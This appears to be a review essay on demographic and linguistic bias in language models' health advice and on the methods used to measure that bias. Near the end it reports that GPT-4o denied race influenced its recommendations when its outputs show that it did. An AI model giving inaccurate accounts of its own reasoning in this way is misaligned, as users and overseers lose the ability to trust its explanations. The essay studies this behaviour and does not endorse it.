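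Compared with real patients, Black people were overrepresented in the text for every disease except hepatitis B, and even more overrepresented among GPT-4's generated patients. For hepatitis B, Asian people were slightly overrepresented in the text and heavily overrepresented among GPT-4's patients. These results fit the idea that a model amplifies skews in its training text. The tuberculosis results don't, because Hispanic people were underrepresented in the text but overrepresented in GPT-4's output. Hansen and colleagues call their results mixed and suggest that some associations may be indirect, for instance because ethnicity is linked to poverty and poverty is linked to illness.

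The counts are uncertain. Writers often mention race only when a person isn't White, which would lower the count for White people. "Black" and "white" are also colours, so a phrase such as "white blood cells" can be miscounted as a mention of White patients. Neither study could reliably filter out such phrases. This may partly explain why White people have the most mentions for nearly every disease in the Pile, while Black people have the most mentions overall in RedPajama. The comparison also assumes that GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published, resembles RedPajama.

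### Changing the patient from inside the model

Word counts can show only a correlation between training text and output. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) intervened directly in OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. This model also described mostly Black patients for sarcoidosis and mostly Asian patients for hepatitis B.

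A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male". They then asked the model to describe a patient with a certain disease and replaced some of the activations for the disease's name with the recorded ones, a technique called activation patching. If this changes the sex of the patient the model describes, the replaced activations must influence it.

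Changing the activations in one middle layer was enough to change the sex of the generated patients. Before the change, 2% of the patients with sarcoidosis and 6% of those with multiple sclerosis were men. After the researchers patched layer 18 and at least doubled the strength of the new activations, all of them were men, and the text remained about as fluent as before. Activations taken from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer also worked, so the activations for a disease's name can contain information about the patient's sex before the model has written anything about the patient.

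Race was harder to change than sex. The relevant activations were spread over an early layer and several middle ones, and patching a single layer had less effect. Patching several neighbouring layers worked better, but Ahsan and colleagues could still only partly control race. If larger models work similarly, removing a racial association without damaging anything else may be harder than removing one about sex. The race experiments on generated patients covered only two diseases and don't show whether the model had learned the real percentages.

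The researchers also removed all mention of the patient's sex from real hospital notes and patched the model's activations as it processed them. Patching could change whether the model classified the patient as at risk of depression, even though the text was the same. The associations that distort invented patients may therefore also affect predictions about real ones.

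## Whether different askers get equally complete and readable answers

Women who ask how much folic acid to take before pregnancy usually need the same answer, whatever their ethnic group. Researchers can therefore decide once what a good answer to such a question contains, then check whether everyone gets it. Even if every answer is correct, some people may get one that leaves out the dose or is too hard to follow.

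### How readability formulas work

Health researchers often measure how hard a text is with two old formulas, Flesch Reading Ease and the Flesch–Kincaid grade level. Both use only the average length of sentences and words:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

grade level = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A higher reading ease score means the text is easier to read. Plain English scores about 60 to 70, and anything below 30 counts as very difficult. The grade level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs to understand the text, with grade 12 being the end of high school.

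The formulas ignore what words mean. "Spleen" counts as easier than "banana" because it has one syllable instead of three. The result also depends on how the software splits text into sentences, which is a problem for chatbot answers because many contain lists. Software usually ends a sentence at a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so it can treat a whole list as one sentence if the items have none of these.

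Suppose an answer has 300 words on 20 short lines, with an average of 1.7 syllables per word. Counting each line as a sentence gives 15 words per sentence, a reading ease of 48 and a grade level of 10. If only five lines end in a full stop, the software calculates 60 words per sentence, a reading ease of 2 and a grade level of 28.

### Harder text for Indigenous patients

*Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) used both formulas to compare the advice that a small model, Llama-3-8B, gave to different patients. The study combined four age groups, three sexes (male, female and intersex) and seven ethnic groups into 84 patient profiles. For each profile, the model wrote 500 medical questions without any information about the patient. It then answered each question from a prompt that began with a short description of the patient, which produced 42,000 answers.

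In all five medical fields tested, American Indian and Alaska Native profiles received the hardest text to read, followed by Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander profiles. White and Asian profiles received the easiest. Mental health advice for American Indian and Alaska Native profiles had the lowest average reading ease score, −8.7. Black profiles and those of the two Indigenous groups also received the longest answers.

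Scores this low suggest that the formula handled lists incorrectly. Both formulas use the same two averages, so those averages can be calculated for each sex from the published scores.

| Profiles | Reading ease | Grade level | Implied words per sentence | Implied syllables per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 5.9 | 22.5 | 41 | 1.89 |
| Female | 4.8 | 22.7 | 41 | 1.90 |
| Intersex | −3.5 | 24.6 | 44 | 1.96 |

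Chatbots rarely write 41-word sentences, so the software probably counted many lists as single sentences. The absolute scores are therefore a poor measure of how hard the advice was to read. Differences between groups could still be real, or they could arise because some groups' answers contained more or longer lists.

The groups' names may also affect readability scores. "American Indian or Alaska Native" averages 2.6 syllables per word, while "White" has one. Adding the longer name three times to a 300-word answer that averages 1.9 syllables per word lowers its reading ease score by about 3 points, although the medical advice is no harder to understand. Removing the names before scoring would show how much of the gap in scores between groups they explain.

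Each profile had its own sample of questions, so some groups may have received harder ones by chance. This makes the comparison less precise than asking every profile the same 500 questions, but it probably doesn't explain why Indigenous patients came last in all five fields. Each ethnic group had 6,000 questions in total, and if the groups' scores differed only by chance, the same group would come last in every field about once in 2,400 times.

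Kondrup and Imouza also report that the largest gaps were about twice as large when they compared combinations of sex and ethnicity instead of ethnicity alone. The effects of sex and ethnicity could simply add up to produce this, although they describe it as an amplification. If being intersex lowers the score by 9 points and belonging to a certain ethnic group lowers it by another 9, the score for an intersex person in that group is 18 points lower, even if neither effect strengthens the other. The largest gap between combinations is also likely to be bigger by chance, because there are 210 pairs of combinations to compare but only 21 pairs of ethnic groups.

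Saha, Churchill and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication*, used the same 50 questions for every group and added a sentence such as "I am Asian" or "I am a non-native English speaker" to each. They measured how similar each answer was to the answer without the added sentence. But they collected only one answer per version, and seven of the eight models ran at temperature 1, so some of the differences would have appeared even with an identical prompt. A similarity score also doesn't show whether a changed answer is better or worse.

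### A study that found few differences

Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Racial and Ethnic Bias in Text Generation by Large Language Models*, found almost no differences by race in the instructions that models wrote for patients to follow after leaving hospital. They gave four models, including GPT-4 and Llama3-70b, the records of 100 hospital encounters of patients with HIV. They submitted each record four times, changing only whether the patient was African American, Asian, Hispanic White or non-Hispanic White, so each model wrote 400 sets of instructions.

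They compared the texts' readability, emotional tone, most frequent words and number of named entities, such as people, places and organisations. The p-values for reading ease ranged from 0.26 to 0.83. Only one of the 28 published tests was significant, which is about what chance would produce. That test compared the number of named entities in GPT-4's texts and had a p-value of 0.047, but no two groups differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

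Hanna and colleagues' results conflict with those of *Dr. Bias* less than they seem to, partly because their study did not include the Indigenous groups, for which Kondrup and Imouza found the hardest text to read. White and Asian patients had similar scores in both studies. The main disagreement is about Black patients, whose answers were among the longest and hardest to read in *Dr. Bias*.

The tasks also differed. Hanna and colleagues gave the models a table in which race was one of several entries, and prescribed a structure for the instructions. Instructions with a fixed structure leave less room for differences than open answers to patients' questions.

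The study could also have missed small differences. Its tests treated the four versions of each record as if they came from unrelated patients. Comparing the versions of each record with one another would have removed the variation between patients, which is unrelated to race, and made the tests more sensitive. The researchers warn that 100 encounters may be too few and that measures such as tone and readability don't capture every kind of bias. For example, two texts can be equally readable even if only one mentions an important warning sign.

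### Checking answers against a list

A completeness checklist can detect such omissions. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, wrote one for each of 60 low-risk medical questions, using clinical guidelines. The checklist for folic acid includes:

- what folic acid does in the body,
- when the neural tube (which becomes the brain and spinal cord) closes in the embryo,
- the standard dose of 0.4 mg a day, from at least three months before conception to the end of the first trimester, and
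- the higher dose of 4–5 mg a day for women at high risk.

A separate entry covers the practical guidance an answer should give, in this case the dose and timing.

The researchers wrote each question in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial style, and with wording that suggested high or low health literacy (the ability to understand and use health information). For example, one version has "the 9-valent human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine" where another has "the 9-type HPV shot". They combined these eight versions with three ways of opening the question and three framings, such as a remark that the user knows the model isn't a doctor. This gave 72 versions of each question and 4,320 prompts in total. Five models answered them: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B.

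A smaller OpenAI model then judged each answer against the checklist, giving scores from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) for completeness and practical guidance. A third score measured whether the answer had lost important content in becoming simpler. Using plain words, such as "high blood sugar" instead of "hyperglycaemia", did not count against an answer, but replacing a specific threshold with a vague phrase did.

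Medically trained members of the team scored 230 answers to check the judge. The judge's scores matched theirs exactly in 83% of cases for completeness, 82% for lost content and 73% for practical guidance, and were almost never more than one point off. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more, was between 0.77 and 0.82 (1 would be perfect). This is good agreement, although the human scorers were co-authors who knew what the study was about.

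One-point errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers, unless the judge scores one kind of answer more strictly. Xu and colleagues found no sign that the judge favoured GPT-5.4, which comes from the same company. Checking whether the judge is equally strict with answers to plain and technical questions would be even more useful, because that comparison is the study's main result.

Two co-authors also checked the 230 answers and found no factual errors. But all five models lost more content when the wording suggested low health literacy. The average difference was 0.12 points for lost content, 0.10 for completeness and 0.08 for practical guidance. Colloquial style on its own made hardly any difference.

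Small average changes can hide larger changes in individual answers. The researchers matched each low-literacy prompt with the high-literacy version of the same question. Depending on the model, the low-literacy answer scored at least one point worse for lost content in 17–26% of pairs, and at least two points worse in 1–3%. In one pair about choosing foods that raise blood sugar slowly, only the high-literacy answer gave the cutoff for the glycaemic index, which measures how quickly a food raises blood sugar.

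Some answers scored worse with low-literacy wording, and others scored better. For GPT-5.4, 510 of the 2,160 pairs were one point worse and 53 were at least two points worse, a total loss of at least 616 points. The average over all pairs was only 0.158 points worse, or about 341 points in total, so the remaining pairs must have improved by at least 275 points combined. Some of the changes in both directions may be random, in which case the 17–26% overstates how often low-literacy wording caused a worse answer.

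The low-literacy wording may also have made some questions less specific. The technical version of one question names the Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7 scale, while a plain version describes a seven-question checklist about worry. A model might give a vaguer answer to the plain version because the wording identifies the questionnaire less clearly, not because it suggests the user wants less detail.

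Some omissions matter more than others. Someone who asks in everyday words how to take folic acid needs to know the dose but not the vitamin's role in DNA synthesis. A checklist, like a list of conditions, should therefore give more weight to its most important entries.

Xu and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told the models to adapt only the language of their answers, not the medical content. This prompt lowered the lost-content score by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen, but slightly raised it for DeepSeek. These are averages over all prompts, so they don't show whether the gap between plain and technical wording shrank.

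### What phrasing can show about ethnic groups

The prompts in *MIRA* never mention ethnicity, so the study cannot show whether a model gives a Hmong American a less complete answer than a White American who asks in the same words. It does show how a group could get less complete answers even from a model that ignores ethnicity, if people in the group used plain wording more often, for instance because more of them learned English as adults.

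The average difference between groups would probably be small. If 60% of one group and 30% of another used low-literacy wording, and scores differed by 0.117 points between the two kinds of wording, the groups' average scores would differ by 0.3 × 0.117, or about 0.035 points on the five-point scale. The effect could still matter for the few people whose answers lose a dose or a threshold.

To estimate the real size of this effect, researchers would need data on how members of each group phrase their questions. Xu and colleagues compared their results with answers to 300 real posts from Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Models that lost more content in the test also tended to lose more with the real posts (correlations of 0.71 to 0.87). That comparison ranks models and languages, so it doesn't show how the wording of a real post affects the answer or how wording differs between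 ethnic groups.

### Accuracy in different languages

Many members of minority groups can also ask in a language other than English. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, 2026) reports that 27.3 million US residents prefer one.

Some recent tests found only small differences between languages. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 chatbots on 150 yes-or-no questions through their public websites in May 2025. The chatbots answered 95.3% correctly in English and 93.8% in Chinese, which was not a significant difference. A rough calculation puts the difference between about 0 and 3 percentage points, so a large gap in accuracy is unlikely for these questions. But a correct yes-or-no answer can still leave out much of what the person needs to know.

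The gaps are larger in some other languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 medical items in each of nine languages, and two medical experts reviewed every translation. On the multiple-choice and logic items, the models' average accuracy was higher in English than in any other language tested.

| Language | Average loss compared with English (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish and Portuguese | 2.1–3.8 |
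| Thai | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 6.1 |
| Chinese | 6.5 |
| Swahili | 15.4 |
| Zulu | 28.9 |

The five proprietary models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than these averages. Their accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu combined was only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower than in the other six languages. Among models that anyone can download, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5 72B had almost the same overall accuracy, but Gemma's gap was 9.7 points and Qwen's was 26.8. The choice of model therefore matters much more for someone who asks in Zulu than for someone who asks in English.

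The pattern was similar for open-ended questions. GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 out of 5 in the six languages with more training text and 4.35 in the other three, while all eight non-proprietary models scored lower in the second group. Half of all answers in Swahili and 64% in Zulu had problems with medical terms.

Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, tested more languages, using seven mostly small models. They translated 1,975 health claims approved by British or EU regulators, covering 21 languages in all, and asked the models whether the evidence supported each claim. Accuracy was about 97% in English, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. Because every claim was true, a model that always answered "supported" would have scored 100%. The models may therefore have scored lower in Korean and Persian because they were less likely to call any claim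 supported, true or false, rather than because their health information was less accurate.

Translation can also affect the results. Garg and Fetzer used a model to translate the claims and checked the translations by translating them back into English. *HealMed* compared machine translations with expert-revised versions. The revisions changed measured accuracy by an average of 4.9 points in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others. The change in Thai is nearly as large as the 5.9-point gap between Thai and English, so measurements of that gap that rely on machine translation could be badly wrong.

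Researchers also need to score every language the same way. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports scores for two models on 30 health conversations in six languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.44 in English, its lowest result, and 0.69 in Korean. But a model scored the English answers, while pairs of medical experts scored the rest, so the gap may reflect a stricter judge rather than worse answers in English. The differences between Korean (0.69), Swahili (0.68) and Yoruba (0.54) are easier to interpret because people scored all three, though each language had its own experts.

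Each language needs its own readability formula because typical word length differs between languages. Cheng, Anampa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Their Responses to Most Searched Spanish Cancer Questions*, used one designed for Spanish. Six chatbot versions from March 2024 wrote at a ninth-grade level on average, above the sixth-grade level that the American Medical Association recommends. The answers also met only 36% of the criteria for telling readers clearly what to do. The study had no English answers, so it can't show whether chatbots answer worse in Spanish than in English. Still, Spanish speakers would have had trouble with these answers even if the English ones were no better.

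### Different answers in different languages

A consistency test checks whether a model gives the same answer in two languages. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (Schlicht, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' English answers with their answers in German, Turkish and Chinese. Another model divided each answer into five parts, including the direct answer, the evidence and the advice to see a professional, and judged whether each part matched the English version.

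Depending on the model and language, 15–38% of the direct answers were inconsistent with the English ones. Averaged over all five parts of the answer, the share was 40–68%. "Inconsistent" covered anything from a contradiction to a partial match, as well as a part that was missing from one answer. For example, if the English answer cited a guideline and the Turkish one did not, the evidence part counted as inconsistent even if nothing in the Turkish answer was wrong.

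Consistent answers are also not necessarily accurate, since two answers can agree and both be false. Different answers can both be correct when medical guidelines differ between countries. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of osteoporosis, for which American guidelines use a risk calculator with about ten variables and those in German-speaking countries use one with more than 50. A German answer that recommends the second calculator differs from the English one for a good reason.

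The study by Schlicht and colleagues did not compare answers to English questions with answers to English paraphrases of those questions. Without that baseline for ordinary variation, it is unclear how much of the inconsistency came from the change of language.

### Why language and ethnicity need separate tests

The language of a question does not identify the group the asker belongs to. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. Many Korean Americans also ask their health questions in English, so a test in Korean does not measure the answers they get.

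Suppose a model covers 80% of a checklist when someone asks in English without mentioning ethnicity, and 70% when someone asks in Korean and says they are Korean American. The gap could come from the language, the stated ethnicity or both. It would help to also test English questions that state the ethnicity and Korean questions that don't. If the model still covers 80% in English and 70% in Korean, the language is probably responsible.

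The remedy depends on whether the language or the stated ethnicity causes the gap. If the language causes it, better Korean training text or translation could help. Anyaegbuna had four leading models translate 22 medical documents into eight languages, including Korean, Vietnamese and Tagalog. Automated scores indicated that the translations largely preserved the meaning, with no significant difference between widely used languages and those with less training text. Such scores may miss a single wrong digit in a dose, so they don't show that a translated answer is safe. If the stated ethnicity causes the gap, translation would not help, and Korean Americans who ask in English would be affected too.

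The effect of a model's weaker skills in a language can't be completely separated from the effect of the asker's apparent identity, because a question in Korean also suggests that the person asking is Korean. Saha and colleagues' sentence "I am a non-native English speaker" mentions the user's language background but leaves the question in fluent English, so any consistent effect comes from the statement and not from worse language skills in the model.

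Many smaller groups would need new tests, because none of the language studies described here includes Hmong, Lao, Khmer or Burmese. *HealMed*'s results for Thai are much better than those for Swahili and Zulu, so the gap in one language is a poor guide to the gap in another.

### Who decides whether an answer is biased

A checklist can show that an answer omits a dose, but not that it contains a stereotype or leaves a prejudiced question unchallenged. Researchers usually have people judge these problems, and the results depend on whom they ask.

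For *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024), Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues asked 11 physicians, nine experts in health equity (fairness in health between groups) and 262 US consumers to judge answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. They also published EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 questions designed to provoke biased answers. Some contain a prejudiced assumption, some concern health inequalities in the United States, and some are pairs that differ only in the patient's identity or location.

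The raters looked for six kinds of bias: inaccuracy for some groups, leaving out some groups' experiences, stereotypes, ignoring social causes of poor health, failing to correct a biased question, and withholding information or opportunities. They judged single answers, chose the less biased of two answers to the same question, or compared the answers to a pair of questions. For the paired questions, they first decided whether the two questions called for different answers, so a justified difference did not automatically count as bias.

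The equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of the answers to EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3.0% for ordinary health questions. Physicians reported bias in a similar share of the EquityMedQA answers, 14.1%. But on a mixed set of 240 ordinary and provocative questions, the equity experts reported bias in 22.0% of ratings and the physicians in 7.8%. Consumers, who rated only this set, reported bias more often than either group of experts. Younger consumers reported bias more often than older ones, and Black consumers more often than White ones.

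Equity experts were also more likely than physicians to think that the two questions in a pair had different ideal answers. For pairs that people had written by hand, equity experts reported bias in 18.3% of cases and physicians in 12.7%, but the margins of error overlapped.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may focus on biological explanations, equity experts on social ones, and consumers on their own experience. Consumers may also report bias as a precaution when they lack the medical knowledge to judge an answer. Because the raters were not asked about the general quality of the answers, some may have marked poor answers as biased.

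Agreement within each group of raters was modest at best, so the way researchers combine the ratings can change the result. In one answer, Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked it as biased, so the answer would have passed a majority vote in both groups.

If each rater has a 20% chance of noticing such an error, a majority of five will catch it only 6% of the time, while at least one of the five will notice it 67% of the time. But counting any single report as bias produces more false alarms. If each rater wrongly reports bias in 3% of good answers, at least one of the five will do so in 14% of them. Researchers could use single reports to select answers for the raters to discuss before deciding.

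The choice of raters should also depend on the kind of error. A doctor is more likely than a patient to notice an outdated formula for kidney function, though most of Pfohl and colleagues' expert raters did not report bias in answers that recommended a formula adjusted for race. A Hmong American may be more likely than a doctor to notice a stereotype about Hmong families. The consumer panel matched the US population by age and race, so it probably included fewer than 20 Asian Americans, too few to represent even the larger Asian American groups separately.

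Human panels of this size are expensive, and later studies have relied more on model judges. *MIRA* used a model to score every answer for completeness, and *HealMed* used one to score the answers to its open questions. In both studies, people checked a sample of the model's scores. Model judges can score tens of thousands of answers, but a judge that agrees well with doctors on missing doses may not recognise a stereotype. To test this, researchers would have to compare its scores with those of people from the group concerned.

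## Tailoring to culture without stereotyping

Health advice can be correct and readable but still hard to act on if it ignores a person's diet, family life or beliefs. Someone fasting during Ramadan, for example, can't take a tablet with breakfast, lunch and dinner. But a chatbot that assumed every Afghan American fasts would be wrong about some of them.

Generic advice also reflects cultural assumptions. Bui and colleagues cite Africa Health Check, a benchmark on which medical models recommended Western treatments by default, even where the local health system would prescribe something else. They also cite researchers who held workshops with citizens and health professionals in Latin America and concluded that culturally appropriate advice has to consider money, infrastructure and distance as well as customs.

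Tailored advice can put people off. In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* (Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2026), Black women in the United States watched a short animation of a chatbot that encouraged breast cancer screening. The researchers had developed it with an organisation for Black breast cancer survivors. In four of the five versions, the chatbot appeared as a Black woman, either a doctor or a cancer survivor. The women trusted the polite doctor most. Some found the character relatable, but others found it stereotypical or patronising. The chatbot followed a fixed script, so these reactions were not caused by a language model's mistakes.

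Models can also tailor advice to a patient's culture but overlook their medical needs. In *Bridging Gaps in Cancer Care*, ChatGPT and Gemini adjusted meal plans for breast cancer patients to their stated culture, location and budget, but not to the stage of their cancer or their other illnesses. A plan could therefore suit a Vietnamese patient's usual cooking but be wrong for their kidney disease.

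### How CCBench-Health works

CCBench-Health tests whether a model can work out which customs a particular user follows. In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) started from health profiles of Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese cultures. The profiles come from Mosaica, a knowledge base that culture experts compile from interviews with the communities. A Gemini model extracted values, such as respect for authority, and 95 norms, which are behaviours linked to those values. The researchers checked the results by hand.

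They then created ten invented users, called personas, for each culture and randomly chose which values each one held. A value counts as +1 if the persona holds it and −1 if not. The persona follows a norm if the average for the values behind it is positive, and avoids the norm if the average is negative. If the average is zero, the persona is neutral and the norm doesn't count.

For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask questions depends on respect for authority and on politeness. A persona who holds both values hesitates, one who holds neither asks freely, and one who holds only one is neutral. Fasting during Ramadan depends on religious adherence alone, so every Afghan persona either follows or avoids it.

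OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 18 earlier conversations for each persona, three about health or lifestyle and 15 that began with a message from a real chatbot user. The personas never name their culture, but they may greet the chatbot with "Namaste" or mention eating halal food. Some cultural norms appear only in how a persona talks, such as saying "yes" to show they are listening rather than agreeing.

The tested model reads these conversations and then answers a health question. Pairing the personas with 52 real questions from online health forums gives 3,120 combinations. For every norm that a persona follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation for how the answer should account for that norm, then judged whether the answer followed the recommendation.

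The follow rate is the share of recommendations met for norms the persona follows, and the avoid rate is the share met for norms the persona avoids. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × follow rate × avoid rate / (follow rate + avoid rate)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. Rates of 6.5% and 51.7% give a score of 0.115, although their ordinary average is 0.291. A model therefore can't get a high score by serving only the personas who reject their culture's norms.

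### What the scores show

The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five models tested.

| What the model received besides the question | Follow rate | Avoid rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 47.3% | 0.065 |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% | 0.115 |
| Earlier conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.172 |
| A list of the persona's norms | 22.2% | 50.9% | 0.309 |

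The published score for the first row is 0.036, but the formula gives 0.065 for the two rates in that row. The published scores in the other rows match the formula. The published scores therefore make the earlier conversations look more helpful than the rates do.

A model that receives only the question cannot adapt to the persona, so the avoid rate of 47.3% in the first row is not evidence of adaptation. An answer that never mentions religion automatically suits someone who doesn't fast. Adding the conversations raised the avoid rate by 4.4 percentage points and the follow rate by 3.0. Varadarajan and colleagues call the avoid rate "stereotype resistance", but they recognise that it is high mainly because the models' usual answers contain little culture-specific content.

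This also explains their finding that models adapt less to personas who follow more norms. At the rates in the second row, 15.5% of the recommendations would be met for a persona who follows eight norms and avoids two, compared with 42.7% for one who follows two and avoids eight. The gap would appear even if the model handled both personas the same way.

Telling the models the norms outright helped less than one might expect. GPT-5.2 still met fewer than a quarter of the recommendations for norms that the personas followed. Llama 90B's avoid rate fell from 39.7% with no information to 25.5% with the list of norms. Perhaps telling a model that someone doesn't use herbal remedies makes it more likely to mention them.

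### How far to trust the benchmark

The low scores don't necessarily mean the answers were poor. The average Chinese persona follows or avoids nearly 16 norms, and a perfect answer would have to account for all of them. One is to avoid appointments on dates containing 4, 14 or 24. A doctor answering one question would hardly cover so many. The researchers also chose questions that GPT-5.2 rated as relevant to over 90% of the norms, so the test probably requires more cultural adaptation than most health questions do.

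Some of the norms are unhealthy. A Chinese persona may stop taking a prescribed medicine once symptoms subside, and an Afghan one may eat a lot of sugar and drink little water. People who checked a sample of the answers counted an answer as competent if it matched the persona's preference. But a good answer would explain why the patient should finish the medicine. Whether such an answer earned a point would depend on how GPT-5.2 had worded the recommendation. The benchmark has no separate score for medical accuracy.

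All the norms in CCBench-Health come from one source, but people from the same country often disagree about what is customary. In *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026), 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States judged everyday situations in which a local norm conflicted with a personal preference. They agreed least about situations set in their own country. CCBench-Health allows for some disagreement by letting personas reject norms. But it assigns values at random with even odds, so about half of its Afghan personas can be expected to reject religious adherence. This helps test whether a model takes the individual into account, but the average score doesn't show how well the model would serve real Afghans.

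The personas' conversations are also a model's simulation of how such people talk. Real users may reveal less about their customs, or reveal them in ways that GPT-5.2 wouldn't generate.

The judge, GPT-5.2, is another weakness. Two people annotated 50 answers and agreed with each other 74% of the time, while GPT-5.2 agreed with one of them 64% of the time and with the other 62%. With so few answers, each figure has a margin of error of 12 to 13 percentage points, so the judge might be nearly as reliable as a person or little better than chance. Two raters who each marked a random quarter of the answers as competent would agree on 62.5% of them on average. The paper reports no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

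Judging errors matter most when the true follow rate is low. If a judge wrongly passed 5% of unmet recommendations, a model that met none would still score 5%, close to GPT-5.2's 6.5%.

Model judges can do better on a similar task. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two model judges assessed whether answers fitted a documented cultural norm, and they agreed with people about 86% of the time. However, a judge that works for one culture may fail for another. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared model judges with members of five African communities who rated AI-generated stories. For the Luo, all five judges' scores correlated strongly with the members' ratings (0.82 to 0.89), but for the AmaXhosa, none of the correlations was significant. If the 50 annotated answers in CCBench-Health are evenly spread, there are only about eight per culture, too few to reveal such a problem. The judge could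 be part of the reason that Afghan personas averaged only 0.088.

GPT-5.2 might also have favoured its own answers, though the results show no clear sign of this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher (0.318) when the models were given the norms directly.

Models do much better on simpler tests of cultural fit. In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, proprietary models gave dietary advice in Turkish for invented patients, and the advice scored 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for cultural appropriateness. A model can probably do well on such a test by suggesting familiar Turkish foods, without identifying which customs a particular patient follows.

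### When a recommendation depends on race

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models distinguish between users who state their ethnicity, and may want a tailored answer, and users who only reveal it in passing, and may not. The researchers sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models, asking for universities or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. In each request, the user stated that they were White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, hinted at it or gave no sign of it. The researchers used official statistics to calculate the share of people in each recommended place who belonged to the user's group.

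That share rose clearly when users stated a race other than White. Hints, such as mentioning an organisation associated with the group, had a smaller but consistent effect, while dialect had little or no effect. White users got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race. Leaving identity out therefore removed the stereotypes but produced answers that fitted White users best.

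The researchers also asked the models whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations. The table shows the average share of residents from the user's own group in the neighbourhoods that GPT-4o recommended.

| User | Model said race played a part | Model said it did not | User's race not revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35.6% | 15.9% | 12.5% |
| Hispanic | 49.0% | 38.3% | 35.2% |
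| Asian | 18.5% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| White | – | 39.3% | 39.2% |

Even when GPT-4o denied that race had influenced its answers, the neighbourhoods it recommended to non-White users had more people from their own group than those it recommended to users who hadn't revealed their race. This shift was much larger when the model admitted an influence, so the denials were somewhat informative. But users can't rely on a model's explanation to find out whether it tailored an answer to their race.

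These figures measure tailoring, not quality, because a neighbourhood with more Asian residents isn't necessarily a better or worse recommendation for an Asian user. The study also didn't cover health. Researchers could adapt its design by, for instance, adding a passing mention of a Korean church to a question about stomach pain, then checking whether the advice changed and whether the response acknowledged the mention's influence.

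Tailoring can also narrow the options people hear about. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models left out more useful options when they had a user's profile or earlier information about the user. In a health answer, a model might leave out a standard treatment because the user had once asked about herbal remedies.

### Knowing the group or knowing the person

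Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether personal details help a model understand an individual. They had seven models answer 55 questions from the World Values Survey on behalf of 1,000 real participants. The models were given no information about the person, a demographic profile, or an invented career or investment conversation based on that profile.

When GPT-5.1 was given a person's profile, its answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were in 80.8% of cases. When it was given a conversation, the figure was 32.4%. The corresponding figure for people is about 50%. These results support CCBench-Health's use of earlier conversations in place of labels.

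But although the conversations made GPT-5.1 stereotype less, they didn't help it predict what the person thought. The average correlation between its answers and the person's real ones was 0.584 with no information, 0.613 with a profile, and 0.539 or 0.574 with a conversation, depending on the topic. Health conversations might help more, because they can contain facts that matter directly to the advice, such as what someone eats.

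### Unstable tests of cultural values

Researchers often test whether a model is "aligned" with a culture by giving it a survey and comparing its answers with those of people from different countries. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined how reliable this method is with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They first changed only the format of 180 survey questions, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift in the model's answers was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. A change of format could therefore make a model's answers look like those of a different country.

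They also tested whether agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others. When they grouped 65 countries by only one or two of six cultural dimensions, the groups matched those based on all six little better than chance. This was true of people's answers as well as the models'. So a model that matches Vietnamese attitudes to authority may not match Vietnamese attitudes to saving for the future.

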